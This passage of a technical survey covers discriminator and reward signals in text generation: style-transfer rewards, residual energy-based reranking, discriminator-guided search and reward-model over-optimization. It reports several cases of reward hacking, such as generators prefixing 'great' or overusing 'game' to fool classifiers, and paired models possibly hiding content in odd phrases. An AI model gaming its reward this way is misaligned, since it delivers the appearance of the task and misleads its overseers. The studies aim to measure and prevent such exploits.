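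Shen, Lei and colleagues took an adversarial approach in 2017, which Yang, Hu and colleagues describe in *Unsupervised Text Style Transfer using Language Models as Discriminators* (2018). An encoder turns each sentence into a content code, and one discriminator is trained to distinguish the codes of positive sentences from those of negative ones. Two more discriminators compare transferred sentences with real ones using the decoder's internal states, as in professor forcing.

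Matching these distributions doesn't guarantee that a particular sentence keeps its content. Suppose half the reviews of each sentiment are about pizza and half are about service. The decoder could use one code for pizza in negative sentences and service in positive ones, and another code for the reverse. It would still reconstruct every original sentence, and no discriminator would detect a mismatch, but transfer would change the topic of every sentence.

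Yang and colleagues replaced the binary discriminators with a language model trained on sentences in the target style. The model scores a sentence by summing the log-probabilities of its words, so it shows which words are unlikely. Gumbel-softmax lets the gradient pass back to the generator. They had planned to use generated sentences as negative examples too, but this made training diverge easily. Adding the negatives also lowered BLEU from 49.3 to 44.2 on a test of deciphering text in which every word had been replaced. They left the negatives out of their later experiments, so the "discriminator" there is a fixed reward.

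These are the reported results on Yelp sentiment. BLEU compares each rewrite with its original. Real sentences have perplexities of 35.8 (negative) and 38.8 (positive).

| System | Classifier accuracy | BLEU | Perplexity, new negative sentences | Perplexity, new positive sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shen and colleagues | 79.5% | 12.4 | 50.4 | 52.7 |
| Hu and colleagues | 87.7% | 65.6 | 115.6 | 239.8 |
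| Language model | 83.3% | 38.6 | 30.3 | 42.1 |
| Language model and classifier | 91.2% | 57.8 | 47.0 | 60.9 |

The systems' outputs explain the numbers. Given "maintenance is equally incompetent", Shen and colleagues' system wrote "everything is terrific professional", which no longer mentions maintenance. The classifier-guided system changed only the last word, but the result, "maintenance is equally hilarious", makes no sense.

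The language model caused a different problem. The generator changed "my goodness it was so gross" to "my food it was so good", replacing a less common word with a more common one. For a fixed language model, the loss is lowest when the generator always picks the language model's most probable word. Yang and colleagues state instead that it is lowest when the generator's word probabilities match the language model's. If the language model gives two words probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, the loss is 0.67 when the generator matches them and 0.51 when it always picks the first. Favoring the most probable word would explain the bland vocabulary, and why the negative rewrites had a lower perplexity than real negative reviews.

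Combining the two scores worked best in the paper's examples ("maintenance is equally great"). This makes sense because the language model estimates $\log p_+(x)$, which is low for nonsense, and the classifier adds the contrast with negative reviews.

### Separate rewards for style, content and fluency

Reinforcement learning lets researchers add any score they can compute. *Reinforcement Learning Based Text Style Transfer without Parallel Training Corpus* (2019) introduced a system called RLS, whose reward for a finished sentence is

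$$1.0\,f_{\text{style}} + 0.5\,f_{\text{content}} + 0.5\,f_{\text{fluency}}$$

A classifier provides the style score, and the fluency score is the average log-probability per word under a language model. The content score depends on how far the word vectors of the original must move to match those of the rewrite. SeqGAN's rollouts supply a score after each word.

A classifier trained only once didn't get RLS to write in the target style, so the researchers kept training it to separate human sentences in that style from generated ones. Some outputs were still poor. For example, RLS rewrote "Crap fries, hard hamburger buns, burger tasted like crap!" as "Love you fries, burgers, always fun burger, authentic!" Such outputs were probably exceptions, since human raters gave the positive rewrites an average of 5.5 out of 6 for fluency.

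Luo, Li and colleagues (2019), in *A Dual Reinforcement Learning Framework for Unsupervised Text Style Transfer*, kept the classifier fixed and trained two models, one for each direction. Their content reward is cycle reconstruction, the probability that the backward model recovers the original sentence from the rewrite. Pang and Gimpel used a similar check the same year. Luo and colleagues combine the style reward $R_s$ and the content reward $R_c$ in a weighted harmonic mean, which with their settings is

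$$R = \frac{1}{0.2/R_s + 0.8/R_c}$$

They alternate reinforcement learning with maximum likelihood training on artificial pairs. The backward model turns a real positive sentence into a negative one, and the forward model learns to restore the original. Its target is therefore always a sentence that a person wrote. Three annotators rated the results on Yelp from 1 to 5, and a rewrite counted as successful if it got at least 4 on every criterion:

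| Training | Style | Content | Fluency | Successful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewards only | 4.29 | 4.08 | 3.73 | 43% |
| Maximum likelihood only | 3.45 | 4.19 | 4.31 | 41% |
| Both | 4.11 | 4.33 | 4.31 | 54% |

When trained only on rewards, the model might turn "really slow and lazy service" into "really great and great service", which scores well on both style and content. Reconstruction only requires the backward model to recover the original, so the rewrite doesn't have to read well or even state the content clearly. Two models that train together could learn to encode the content in odd phrases that only they can decode.

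### How the weights decide which exploit pays

Suppose the system has to make "the soup was cold and the waiter was rude" positive. Here are five possible rewrites, with invented scores:

| Rewrite | Style $S$ | Content $C$ | Fluency $F$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| great great great great | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| everyone here is lovely | 0.99 | 0.20 | 0.98 |
| the soup was hot and the waiter was friendly | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
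| great the soup was cold and the waiter was rude | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.70 |
| the soup was cold and the waiter was rude | 0.05 | 1.00 | 0.90 |

The third rewrite is the one a user would want. Whether it earns the most depends on the weights:

| Reward | Best rewrite | Its reward | Reward of the good rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|
| $S$ | great great great great | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| $S + F$ | everyone here is lovely | 1.97 | 1.90 |
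| $S + C + F$ | the good rewrite | 2.70 | 2.70 |
| $S + 3C + F$ | great the soup was cold… | 4.45 | 4.30 |
| $S + 20C + F$ | an exact copy | 20.95 | 17.90 |

With these scores, the good rewrite ranks first only if the content weight is between about 0.12 and 2. A good rewrite has to change some words, so a high content weight penalizes it.

A harmonic mean prevents some of these exploits. With the same style and content scores, Luo and colleagues' formula gives the exact copy 0.21 and the unrelated compliment 0.24, because each scores very low on one criterion. But the sentence with "great" added to the front gets 0.94, more than the 0.83 for the good rewrite, and combining the rewards differently doesn't help when a text scores well on all of them.

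### "Great" at the front and "game" in the middle

In *On Learning Text Style Transfer with Direct Rewards*, Liu, Neubig and Wieting (2020) fine-tuned the largest GPT-2 (1.5 billion parameters) with separate rewards for style, content and fluency. On Yelp, a version trained without the fluency reward learned to exploit the style reward by putting a strongly emotional word, such as "great", at the start of a sentence and changing little else. A classifier judged 95.2% of its rewrites to have the target sentiment, but only 58.4% after the researchers deleted the first word of each.

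The content reward affects how strongly training favors the trick. With BLEU as the reward, one output was "great this was my first stop in looking for a wedding dress". With a reward based on sentence vectors, the output was "this was my best stop in looking for a wedding dress". BLEU against the original is 91.2 for the first and 64.8 for the second, because adding a word at the front leaves every later word sequence intact. Vector similarity is also higher for the first, but by a smaller margin (95.2 against 81.9).

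The fluency reward didn't solve the problem because it wasn't sensitive enough to one misplaced word. Liu and colleagues therefore added a discriminator that trains against the generator to recognise its output. A word that begins a large share of the rewrites makes them easy to recognise, so the exploit no longer increased the generator's reward. In the final system, deleting the first word lowered accuracy only from 94.2% to 88.2%.

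In the Amazon training data, "game" appears 7,548 times in negative reviews and 58 times in positive ones, so a classifier can treat it as a negative word. A model trained against a fixed classifier exploited this when rewriting positive reviews as negative. In a review of a beef bolognese, it changed "in the oven" to "in the game" and left "it turned out wonderfully" unchanged. It used "game" 291 times in 500 such rewrites, while human rewrites of the same reviews contained the word once.

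Liu and colleagues addressed this by updating the style classifier against the generator. Real negative test reviews contain "game" only 10 times in 500, so a classifier trained with the model's output as counterexamples should learn to treat the word as suspicious. The count fell sharply to 26, but remained far above the 10 in real reviews.

### When a second classifier is fooled too

A natural check is to score the rewrites with a held-out classifier, which was not used to train the generator. If the generator has exploited a quirk of its training classifier, the held-out classifier should score the rewrites lower.

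Liu and colleagues' Amazon results show how this test can fail. They trained the generator with a convolutional network and measured accuracy with fastText, a simpler classifier based on word vectors. They then tried a fine-tuned BERT, a pretrained transformer:

| Source of rewrites | fastText | BERT |
|---|---|---|
| People | 43.0% | 51.3% |
| Final system | 62.2% | 57.6% |
| System that exploits "game" | 83.2% | 70.4% |

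The exploit's lead over the final system falls from 21 points to 13 with BERT as the judge, but both classifiers rank the exploit first and the human rewrites last. All three classifiers were trained on the same reviews, so all three could have learned that "game" is negative. A held-out judge needs different training data as well as a different architecture.

RLS is a less clear case. For informal-to-formal rewriting, its own style module gave it an average score of 0.782, compared with 0.646 for an earlier system. A separate classifier showed a smaller lead, with accuracies of 0.601 and 0.558. This could mean that RLS had partly adapted to its own module. But average score and accuracy are different measures, and on sentiment the separate classifier showed a larger lead for RLS than its own module did.

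A very high classifier accuracy can be a bad sign. On Yelp, Luo and colleagues' classifier accepted 74.0% of human rewrites, but 96.0% of the output of a system that retrieves a real sentence in the target style. The retrieved sentences had a BLEU of only 2.9 with the human rewrites. Liu and colleagues also found a disagreement between the classifier and human raters, on Amazon reviews. An earlier system, Tag&Gen, had an accuracy of 79.9%, compared with 62.2% for Liu and colleagues' system, but the raters scored its change of style slightly lower (1.98 against 2.09 out of 3).

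In *Evaluating Style Transfer for Text*, Mir, Felbo and colleagues (2019) compared automatic scores with human ratings of 244 rewrites from each of three systems. Two classifiers' target-style scores had average correlations of 0.52 and 0.54 with the human style ratings. A correlation of 0.52 accounts for only about 27% of the variation in the ratings. Perplexity had no significant correlation with naturalness. A classifier trained to tell rewrites from originals did better. It agreed with people 66% of the time about which of two sentences was more natural, compared with 50% for guessing.

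Luo and colleagues found a much higher correlation on Yelp, 0.89, but they compared the average scores of whole systems. A classifier can rank systems fairly well and still misjudge many individual sentences. Those errors matter more when the classifier is used as a reward, because a policy gradient raises the probability of sentences that score too high.

Mir and colleagues also ran each system with several settings and found that the settings that changed style more preserved less content and produced less natural text. They recommend comparing systems by their whole trade-off curves, much as Caccia and colleagues did by varying temperature.

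### Style rewards for recent language models

More recent work has made the rewards more detailed. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Unsupervised Controlled Text Generation* (2022) gives each token its own rewards for style, content and fluency. *Unsupervised Text Style Transfer for Controllable Intensity* (2026) uses PPO with one reward for the whole sentence and another for its word choice, to distinguish "positive" from "very positive". These rewards give the generator more guidance, but it could still earn reward by inserting a word like "great" if the classifier scores that word highly.

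*Capturing Classic Authorial Style in Long-Form Story Generation with GRPO Fine-Tuning* (2025) trains a model to write like a particular author. Its reward weights style at 0.6, content at 0.3 and completeness at 0.1. A fixed model scores style by comparing each story with a reference, while completeness requires a suitable length and the closing words "THE END".

GRPO changes the effect of such weights because it subtracts the group's mean reward. If every story in a group earns the full completeness reward, that term cancels out. If the style scores in a group have a standard deviation of 0.02 and the content scores have one of 0.10, the weighted standard deviations are 0.012 and 0.03, so content has more influence even though its weight is half as large.

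The clearest recent warning about over-optimising style comes from speech. *Evaluating and Rewarding LALMs for Expressive Role-Play TTS via Mean Continuation Log-Probability* (2026) uses GRPO to train a model to speak in character. According to the paper, optimising style too hard often damages the content, while rewarding only accurate content makes the speech flat. To prevent "expressive gibberish", the method sets the whole reward to zero when the error rate in the spoken words passes a threshold.

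A threshold like this would also rule out "great great great great" and "everyone here is lovely" in the soup example, but not the sentence with "great" added to the front, which preserves the content almost perfectly. Speech has the advantage that the correct words are known in advance, whereas a text rewrite has to change some words.

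## Residual energy-based models: using the discriminator to choose text

Most of the methods so far use a discriminator's or classifier's score to change the generator. The score can instead be used to choose among texts from a fixed generator. A fixed generator can't collapse or learn to exploit the discriminator, and the discriminator's negatives don't have to change. However, the extra computation moves from training to generation, where the generator may have to produce thousands of candidates for each text that is kept.

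### Four discriminators for long text

Recurrent language models tended to repeat and contradict themselves. In *Learning to Write with Cooperative Discriminators*, Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2018) tried to correct this by using four discriminators to help choose the text as a recurrent model continued passages from novels and hotel reviews. They based the discriminators on the philosopher Paul Grice's maxims that speakers should say as much as necessary but no more (quantity), be truthful (quality), stay relevant (relation) and be clear (manner).

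| Discriminator | Maxim | What it learns to tell apart |
|---|---|---|
| Repetition | Quantity | Human and generated continuations, from how similar each word is to recent ones |
| Entailment | Quality, quantity | Sentence pairs in which one contradicts, follows from or is neutral to the other |
| Relevance | Relation | The true continuation and human continuations of other passages |
| Word choice | Manner | Human and generated continuations, from their words without the order |

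The system searches for the continuation with the highest total

$$f(x) = \log g(x) + \sum_k \lambda_k\, s_k(x)$$

where $g$ is the language model, $s_k$ is the log-probability from the $k$-th discriminator and $\lambda_k$ is its weight. To learn the weights, the system writes a continuation, compares its total with that of the human one, and adjusts the weights to shrink the squared difference.

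Suppose the language model gives the human continuation a log-probability of −100 and the system's own continuation −80, while the repetition discriminator gives them −1 and −5. Weighting the discriminator's scores by 5 makes both totals −105. This loss is minimized when the totals are equal, so it rewards better text only indirectly.

Holtzman and colleagues used beam search, which repeatedly extends a few unfinished texts by one word and keeps the most promising results. When they applied the discriminators only to finished texts, the candidates were too similar for the choice to matter much, so they scored unfinished texts at every step and added some randomness to the selection.

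Crowd workers compared continuations of 100 passages from each source. On both novels and reviews, they preferred the full system to the language model alone 47% of the time and preferred the language model about a third of the time. They preferred the full system to SeqGAN by wider margins, 63% to 17% on novels and 55% to 22% on reviews.

Workers preferred the system's continuations of novels to the real ones, by 53% to 29%. Holtzman and colleagues attributed this to shallow reading, because the real continuations were more surprising and referred back to earlier parts of the book. For hotel reviews, workers preferred the human text by 57% to 25%.

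Most of the benefit came from the repetition discriminator. Used alone on reviews, it beat the language model by 50% to 27%, a bigger margin than all four discriminators together (47% to 34%). None of the other three improved overall quality by itself. The loss used to learn the weights may be part of the reason, since a useless discriminator can still help make two totals equal.

### Turning the score into a correction

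A weighted sum of scores has no obvious correct value. Deng, Bakhtin and colleagues (2020), in *Residual Energy-Based Models for Text Generation*, instead used one discriminator to define a new probability distribution:

$$q(x) = \frac{g(x)\,e^{-E(x)}}{Z}$$

The language model $g$ stays fixed. A second network computes the energy $E(x)$ from the whole text, giving low values to text that looks real. $Z$ makes the probabilities sum to 1. The model is called "residual" because the energy only has to represent what the language model gets wrong.

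Training uses noise-contrastive estimation, which fits a distribution by learning to separate real data from samples of a known "noise" distribution. Here the noise is the language model's own text. Treating $g(x)e^{-E(x)}$ as the probability of real text, the chance that $x$ is real is

$$D(x) = \frac{g(x)\,e^{-E(x)}}{g(x)\,e^{-E(x)}+g(x)} = \frac{1}{1+e^{E(x)}}$$

The language model's probability cancels, and what remains is an ordinary discriminator with the logit $-E(x)$.

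The ideal discriminator's logit is $\log\frac{p(x)}{g(x)}$, so the ideal energy satisfies

$$g(x)\,e^{-E^*(x)} = g(x)\cdot\frac{p(x)}{g(x)} = p(x)$$

The corrected distribution is then exactly the reference distribution, and $Z$ is 1. In the two-sentence language, where the generator writes A and B with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, the correction factors are 0.56 and 5. Multiplying each probability by its factor gives 0.5 for both sentences, as in the reference texts.

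Reinforcement learning with this logit as the reward and a KL penalty of strength $\beta = 1$ has the same solution as a residual model. The residual model reaches it by correcting the generator's output instead of retraining the generator. Unlike the discriminator that Finn and colleagues proposed, the energy doesn't have to model the whole distribution of reference text.

### Resampling four candidates

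Sampling directly from $q$ is impractical because $Z$ is a sum over every possible text. Deng and colleagues approximate it in three steps:

1. Sample $n$ candidates from the language model.
2. Compute the energy $E(x_i)$ of each one.
3. Pick candidate $i$ with probability $e^{-E(x_i)} / \sum_j e^{-E(x_j)}$.

The language model's probabilities don't appear in step 3 because step 1 has already accounted for them: a text that the model writes twice as often turns up twice as often among the candidates. Here are four continuations of "The train was late, so", with invented energies:

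| Candidate | Energy | $e^{-E}$ | Chance of selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| we waited on the platform | −1.0 | 2.72 | 56% |
| we took a taxi instead | −0.5 | 1.65 | 34% |
| the train was late | 1.0 | 0.37 | 8% |
| we waited and waited and waited | 2.0 | 0.14 | 3% |

Ordinary reranking always takes the continuation with the lowest energy, so it would choose the first one every time these four came up. Resampling would instead choose the taxi about a third of the time. It weights each continuation by $e^{-E}$, which equals $D/(1-D)$, the same weight MaliGAN used to train its generator.

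### Perplexity and human preference

Researchers could judge earlier reranking systems only by whether the chosen text looked better. A residual model defines probabilities, so Deng and colleagues could also measure its perplexity if they could estimate $Z$, the average of $e^{-E(x)}$ over the language model's samples.

Taking the logarithm of an average over $n$ samples gives an estimate $T_n$ that is slightly too low on average, by about $c/n$ for some constant $c$. The combination $(2n-1)T_n - 2(n-1)T_{n-1}$ is too high by about the same amount. Together they bracket the true value when $n$ is large enough. (The paper's theorem writes $Z$ where it means $\log Z$.)

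The task was to continue 120 tokens of text with another 40. These are the test perplexities for the stronger, 24-layer language model:

| Model | Parameters | News | Books |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 203M | 14.89 | 18.14 |
| Larger language model | 408M | 13.92 | 18.24 |
| With an energy network that reads left to right | 203M + 203M | 13.81–13.82 | 17.46–17.48 |
| With one that reads in both directions | 203M + 203M | 12.38–12.42 | – |
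| With RoBERTa-Large as the energy network | 203M + 355M | 12.10–12.16 | 15.17–15.22 |

On news, the left-to-right energy network was barely better than a larger language model. Most of the gain came from reading in both directions, which a discriminator can do because it scores text that already exists. At the last token, where the true values could be calculated exactly, the estimates were close to them.

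Human evaluators compared continuations of 333 news passages. They preferred a residual model with RoBERTa-Large to its base language model in 58.9% of cases and to the larger language model in 59.9%. They showed no clear preference for the larger language model over the smaller one, although the larger one's perplexity was almost two points lower. Evaluators preferred human text to the best residual model's in only 55.2% of cases, but the continuations were just 40 tokens long and so had little chance to become incoherent.

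In one correction, the residual model lowered the probability of "binding" after "a legally binding and" from the language model's 0.39 to 0.18. The researchers sampled 10,000 endings for each of 128 possible next words to calculate this, so using the residual model exactly, word by word, would take a lot of computation.

### Stable training, expensive writing

Training a residual model is ordinary classification. The language model is fixed, so researchers can generate the negatives in advance, and the target $\log(p/g)$ doesn't change. The two networks don't have to improve at the same rate, and there is no noise from policy gradients. High discriminator accuracy, which left SeqGAN's generator with too little reward, is much less of a problem when the discriminator is only used to choose text.

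In *Residual Energy-Based Models for Text*, Bakhtin, Deng and colleagues (2020) found that discriminators could reliably recognise a language model's text when they had access to its training data. Larger discriminators and longer generated passages made detection easier.

The first drawback is the amount of computation. For the human evaluation, the system sampled 10,000 candidates, or 400,000 tokens, for each 40-token continuation. The drop in perplexity may explain why it needed so many. RoBERTa-Large lowered the 12-layer model's perplexity on news from 17.57 to about 14.0. Over 40 tokens, this makes a typical human continuation $(17.57/14.0)^{40}$, or about 9,000, times as probable as before. If the texts that should have most of the probability make up only one in 9,000 samples, then 10,000 candidates contain about one of them. At the same improvement per token, an 80-token continuation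 would need about 80 million candidates.

Selection also can't produce text that the language model never generates. Deng and colleagues warn that a poor language model makes the discriminator's task trivial, so the discriminator learns to spot obvious flaws and resampling mostly removes the worst candidates. Finding a good one would take an impractical number of samples.

More candidates also give the discriminator more chances to make a serious mistake. Suppose one text in 5,000 mistakenly gets an energy of −12 and all the others get 0. Four candidates almost never include such a text, but 10,000 include at least one 86% of the time. Each such text has a weight of $e^{12}$, about 163,000, so a single one among 10,000 candidates is chosen in 94% of draws. Deng and colleagues used 10,000 candidates in all their human evaluations, so their ratings can't show at what point a larger search starts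 to make the chosen text worse.

Resampling is somewhat protected against this because its candidates come from the same source as the negatives used in training. A search guided by the discriminator at every word is less protected because it can reach texts that the generator would rarely produce.

### Searching against a discriminator that keeps learning

In *Discriminative Adversarial Search for Abstractive Summarization*, Scialom, Dray and colleagues (2020) tested a beam search guided by a discriminator. The discriminator scores every unfinished summary, and the search ranks the candidates by $\log g(x) + \alpha \log D(x)$. The researchers keep the generator fixed but retrain the discriminator on the summaries that the search finds.

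In preliminary tests, a moderate weight helped and a large one did harm:

| Weight $\alpha$ | BLEU-1, discriminator trained once | BLEU-1, discriminator retrained |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 27.70 | 27.70 |
| 0.5 | 27.51 | 29.70 |
| 1 | 28.38 | 29.25 |
| 5 | 24.26 | 27.47 |

At a weight of 5, the summaries chosen with the fixed discriminator came closest to human ones in how often they repeated three-word sequences, but their BLEU was worse than with no discriminator. This looks like reward exploitation, even though the generator was not trained on the reward. Scialom and colleagues suggest that the search had moved too far from the words to which the generator gave high probability, and that the generator then produced poor continuations. Retraining the discriminator recovered most of the lost BLEU.

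On the full news test, a stronger summariser scored 43.08 on ROUGE-1, which counts matching words. The search scored 42.90 with a fixed discriminator and 44.05 with a retrained one. Summaries had averaged 40 tokens longer than human ones, and searching with the retrained discriminator reduced the gap to 17. There was no human evaluation.

Retraining has a theoretical problem. Suppose the search corrects the two-sentence generator perfectly, from (0.9, 0.1) to (0.5, 0.5). A discriminator retrained on the corrected text gives both sentences 0.5. The next search combines these equal scores with the original generator and returns to (0.9, 0.1). Results improved in the experiments anyway, presumably because fine-tuning kept much of what the discriminator had learned. It is more reliable to build each correction into the generator before training the next discriminator.

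### Teaching the generator from selected text

Lamprier, Scialom and colleagues (2022), in *Generative Cooperative Networks for Natural Language Generation*, do this. In each round, a new discriminator $D_t$ learns to recognise the current generator's text, and the generator then learns by maximum likelihood to imitate

$$q_t(x) \propto g_{t-1}(x)\,D_t(x)$$

The target must include the old generator. If it depended only on $D_t$, a perfect generator would make every text score 0.5, so all texts would be equally good targets and training would push the generator toward random words. With the product, the target for a perfect generator is the generator itself.

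In the two-sentence language with ideal discriminators, weighting by $D$ lowers the share of A from 90% to 79%, 68%, 59% and 55% over four rounds. Weighting by MaliGAN's ratio $D/(1-D)$ would bring it to 50% in one round, but that ratio can become very large when the discriminator makes a mistake, whereas $D$ never exceeds 1.

Lamprier and colleagues prove that this process converges to the reference distribution if both networks reach their optimum in every round. A weaker result needs only a reasonably good discriminator. If the average log-probability it gives to the correct label is at least $\log 0.6$ on both real and generated texts, one exact round lowers the forward KL by at least 0.41. This result doesn't apply near the end of training, when no discriminator can do that well.

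With plain samples from the generator, the update is almost the same as a policy gradient with $D$ as the reward, but it divides the weights by their total in the batch. Better samples come from a tree search, which explores possible continuations of each word and uses the discriminator to judge them. The table gives BLEU scores for T5 with 60 million parameters:

| Training | Questions | Summaries |
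|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood | 16.5 | 11.5 |
| Policy gradient, plain samples | 9.4 | 7.1 |
| The same with a tuned learning-rate schedule | 16.2 | 11.2 |
| Cooperative, plain samples | 16.5 | 11.5 |
| Cooperative, mostly nucleus sampling | 17.5 | 12.0 |
| Policy gradient, tree search, tuned schedule | 17.1 | 11.9 |
| Cooperative, tree search | 18.0 | 12.4 |
| The same, with tree search at test time too | 18.4 | 12.7 |

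Dividing by the total prevented collapse, which otherwise took a tuned schedule to avoid. But with plain samples the result was no better than maximum likelihood, so the improvement came from choosing better texts to imitate. On summaries, training with the search took 32 hours, compared with 8 for nucleus sampling. The lead over SelfGAN, an earlier method that also trains on searched text, was small on summaries, where SelfGAN had reached 12.3.

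*Enhancing Text Generation with Cooperative Training* (2023) makes a related argument against adversarial training, which is that any further feedback from the discriminator moves a perfect generator away from its optimum. With a policy gradient, only the noise in the updates does this, because the updates average to zero if every text scores 0.5.

### Replacing the discriminator with a mediator

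*CoT* (Lu, Yu and colleagues, 2018) had taken a different cooperative approach, which does not involve selecting text. Cooperative Training replaces the discriminator with a mediator, so the two networks both learn to predict text instead of competing. The mediator is a language model trained by maximum likelihood on equal numbers of real and generated texts. It estimates the mixture $(p+g)/2$, and the generator learns to match the mediator's next-word probabilities.

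The ideal mediator's prediction for a word $w$ after the opening $s$ is

$$m(w\mid s) = D^*(s)\,p(w\mid s) + \big(1-D^*(s)\big)\,g(w\mid s)$$

where $D^*(s)$ is the ideal discriminator's score for that opening. Suppose people always continue with "sleep" and the generator does so 75% of the time. If the opening is equally common in both sources, the mediator gives "sleep" 87.5%. If $D^*(s)$ is 0.01, it gives 75.25%, which is almost no correction. Guidance thus still disappears after an opening that only the generator would write, although the first word always has a score of 0.5 and gets useful guidance from the start.

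The generator learns by comparing whole next-word distributions, so it doesn't need REINFORCE. Lu and colleagues drop the part of the gradient that accounts for how a word affects later ones, which reduces noise but adds bias. They report stable training without pretraining, and quality and diversity at least competitive with earlier methods. In Caccia and colleagues' comparison, however, the method did no better than maximum likelihood.

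### Energies in recent decoding methods

Residual energies are also used in diffusion language models, which fill in many missing words at once. Predicting those words separately can produce "she sleep" and "they sleeps", like the crude generator that chose its subject and verb independently. An ideal energy would double the weight of each correct sentence and reduce the weight of the others to zero. *Energy-Based Diffusion Language Models for Text Generation* (2024) trains an energy by noise-contrastive estimation against the diffusion model's predictions. According to the survey *Discrete Diffusion in Large Language and Multimodal Models* (2025), the method then resamples candidates at each generation step, weighting them as Deng and colleagues did.

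Other methods keep the formula but change the source of the score. *The Missing Piece in Pre-trained Model Evaluation* (2026) uses a reward model to shift a frozen language model's output toward higher-scoring answers. The goal is a distribution that stays close to the original model's, not just the highest-reward answer.

Some methods need no classifier, and *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* (2026) describes two of them in terms of energies. DExperts multiplies a model's next-word probabilities by those of an expert model and divides them by those of an "anti-expert". Contrastive decoding scores each plausible word by the ratio of a large model's probability to a small model's. These ratios take little compute, but they adjust one word at a time and don't average over the endings that could follow, which a residual model would have to do to get exact word probabilities.

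Selection is also common for answers to reasoning problems. *Energy-guided Recursive Model* (2026) picks the candidate with the lowest energy, and treats methods such as majority voting as energies too. Cai and colleagues' RARO and R-AIRL both learn from demonstrations. RARO uses a tournament to choose between sampled answers, while R-AIRL reranks them with its learned reward.

A scorer can miss a good candidate even when one is available. *Multilingual Long-Form Speech Instruction Following* (2026) tested this with 17 candidates per input, using likelihood and agreement between candidates as scores instead of a discriminator. Perfect selection would have reduced word errors in speech recognition by 32.1 percentage points and raised the question-answering score by 14.4. Likelihood alone reduced word errors by 24.9 points but made question answering much worse. Combining the two scores reduced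 word errors by 19.3 points but still lowered the question-answering score by 2.9. The gains were consistent only for English and Chinese, so the researchers left reranking out of their German and Italian submissions.

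## Adversarial preference optimization: updating the reward model against the language model

Deng and colleagues did not determine how large a search can get before it starts to pick worse text. Later researchers measured this point for reward models used to train chatbots.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare two responses to the same prompt, and a reward model $r$ learns to score the preferred one higher. The standard training loss, called Bradley–Terry, fits the probability that people prefer $y$ to $y'$ as

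$$Q_r(y \succ y') = \sigma\big(r(y)-r(y')\big)$$

TextGAIL's discriminator used the same formula to compare generated text with human text. In RLHF, the reward model usually stays fixed while the language model trains on its scores.

A fixed reward model is reliable only for responses similar to those people compared, so a language model can exploit it, just as it can a fixed discriminator. For example, if those responses were 50 to 300 words long and people usually preferred the longer one, the language model may learn to write 1,000-word responses, even though nobody has compared responses of that length.

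### Measuring over-optimization

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the human labellers with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters, which could score as many responses as they needed. They trained smaller reward models on 100,000 pairs of responses labelled by the gold model. They then optimised GPT-3 models against these smaller reward models and tracked the gold score.

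Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised model and the initial one. Two formulas fitted the gold score's change, one for best-of-$n$ sampling (keeping the highest-scoring of $n$ responses) and one for reinforcement learning:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the method and the reward model. Both curves rise and then fall. For best-of-$n$, the peak is at $d = \alpha/2\beta$. With $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.2$, for example, the gold score peaks at 1.25 when the KL divergence is 6.25, which corresponds to the best of about 1,400 samples. With 10,000 samples, the score falls to 1.22. The gain falls to zero at four times the KL divergence of the peak for best-of-$n$, and at about 7.4 times that of its own peak for reinforcement learning.

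Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ formula using searches of up to 1,000 samples, then confirmed it with 60,000. Larger reward models and more comparisons both led to higher gold scores. A larger language model gained less from the optimisation, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

A KL penalty didn't help much in these experiments. It raised the learned score at a given KL divergence, but the gold score depended only on the divergence, so the penalty acted like stopping training early. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings.

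Random errors in the reward model alone can't explain the decline. Suppose the learned score is the gold score plus independent, normally distributed noise with the same variance as the gold score. A response with a learned score 4 points above average then has an expected gold score 2 points above average, and one with a learned score 6 points above average has an expected gold score 3 points above. The expected gold score rises half as fast as the learned score, but it keeps rising. A falling gold score requires another kind of error, such as one that grows as the responses become stranger.

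The same rise and fall appears without a separate reward model. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the language model $\pi$ on preference pairs, using $\beta\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$ as the reward in the Bradley–Terry loss. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement learning formula also fits the win rates of such methods, as judged by GPT-4. A quadratic curve in $d$ fit about equally well, so the evidence is stronger for over-optimization than for this exact formula.

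Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how much more optimisation additional comparisons can support. With $M$ comparisons and a KL budget of $K$, they find that the gain grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\; K\}}$$

They derive this from a simplified model in which the quality of each response is an independent draw from a normal distribution. In experiments with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, the formula accounted for 97–99% of the variation. Going from 30,000 to 300,000 comparisons raises $\sqrt{\log M}$ by only 11%, so adding labels is an expensive remedy. However, the proof assumes that whoever picks the pairs knows nothing about which responses are good, so it doesn't cover comparisons collected from a language model that is already improving.

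### APO: new comparisons without new labels

*Adversarial Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced APO, which updates the reward model as the language model changes, without asking people to label the new responses. It assumes that a good reference answer is better than whatever the language model currently writes. With $p$ as the distribution of reference answers, the objective is

$$\min_{r}\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim \pi}[r(x,y)] - \mathbb{E}_{y\sim p}[r(x,y)]$$

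$$\text{subject to}\quad \mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q_r) < \eta_2, \qquad \mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) < \eta_1$$

In the first line, the reward model widens the gap between two average rewards and the language model narrows it, which is close to AREL's objective. The constraint on $\pi$ is the usual KL limit. The new constraint on $r$ requires the reward model's predictions $Q_r$ to stay close to people's preferences $P$.

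In practice, the researchers replace the difference in the first line with the Bradley–Terry loss. The constraint on $r$ becomes a second loss of the same kind, because $\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q_r)$ equals that loss on human comparisons plus a constant. If $y^+$ and $y^-$ are the responses that people chose and rejected, the reward model minimises

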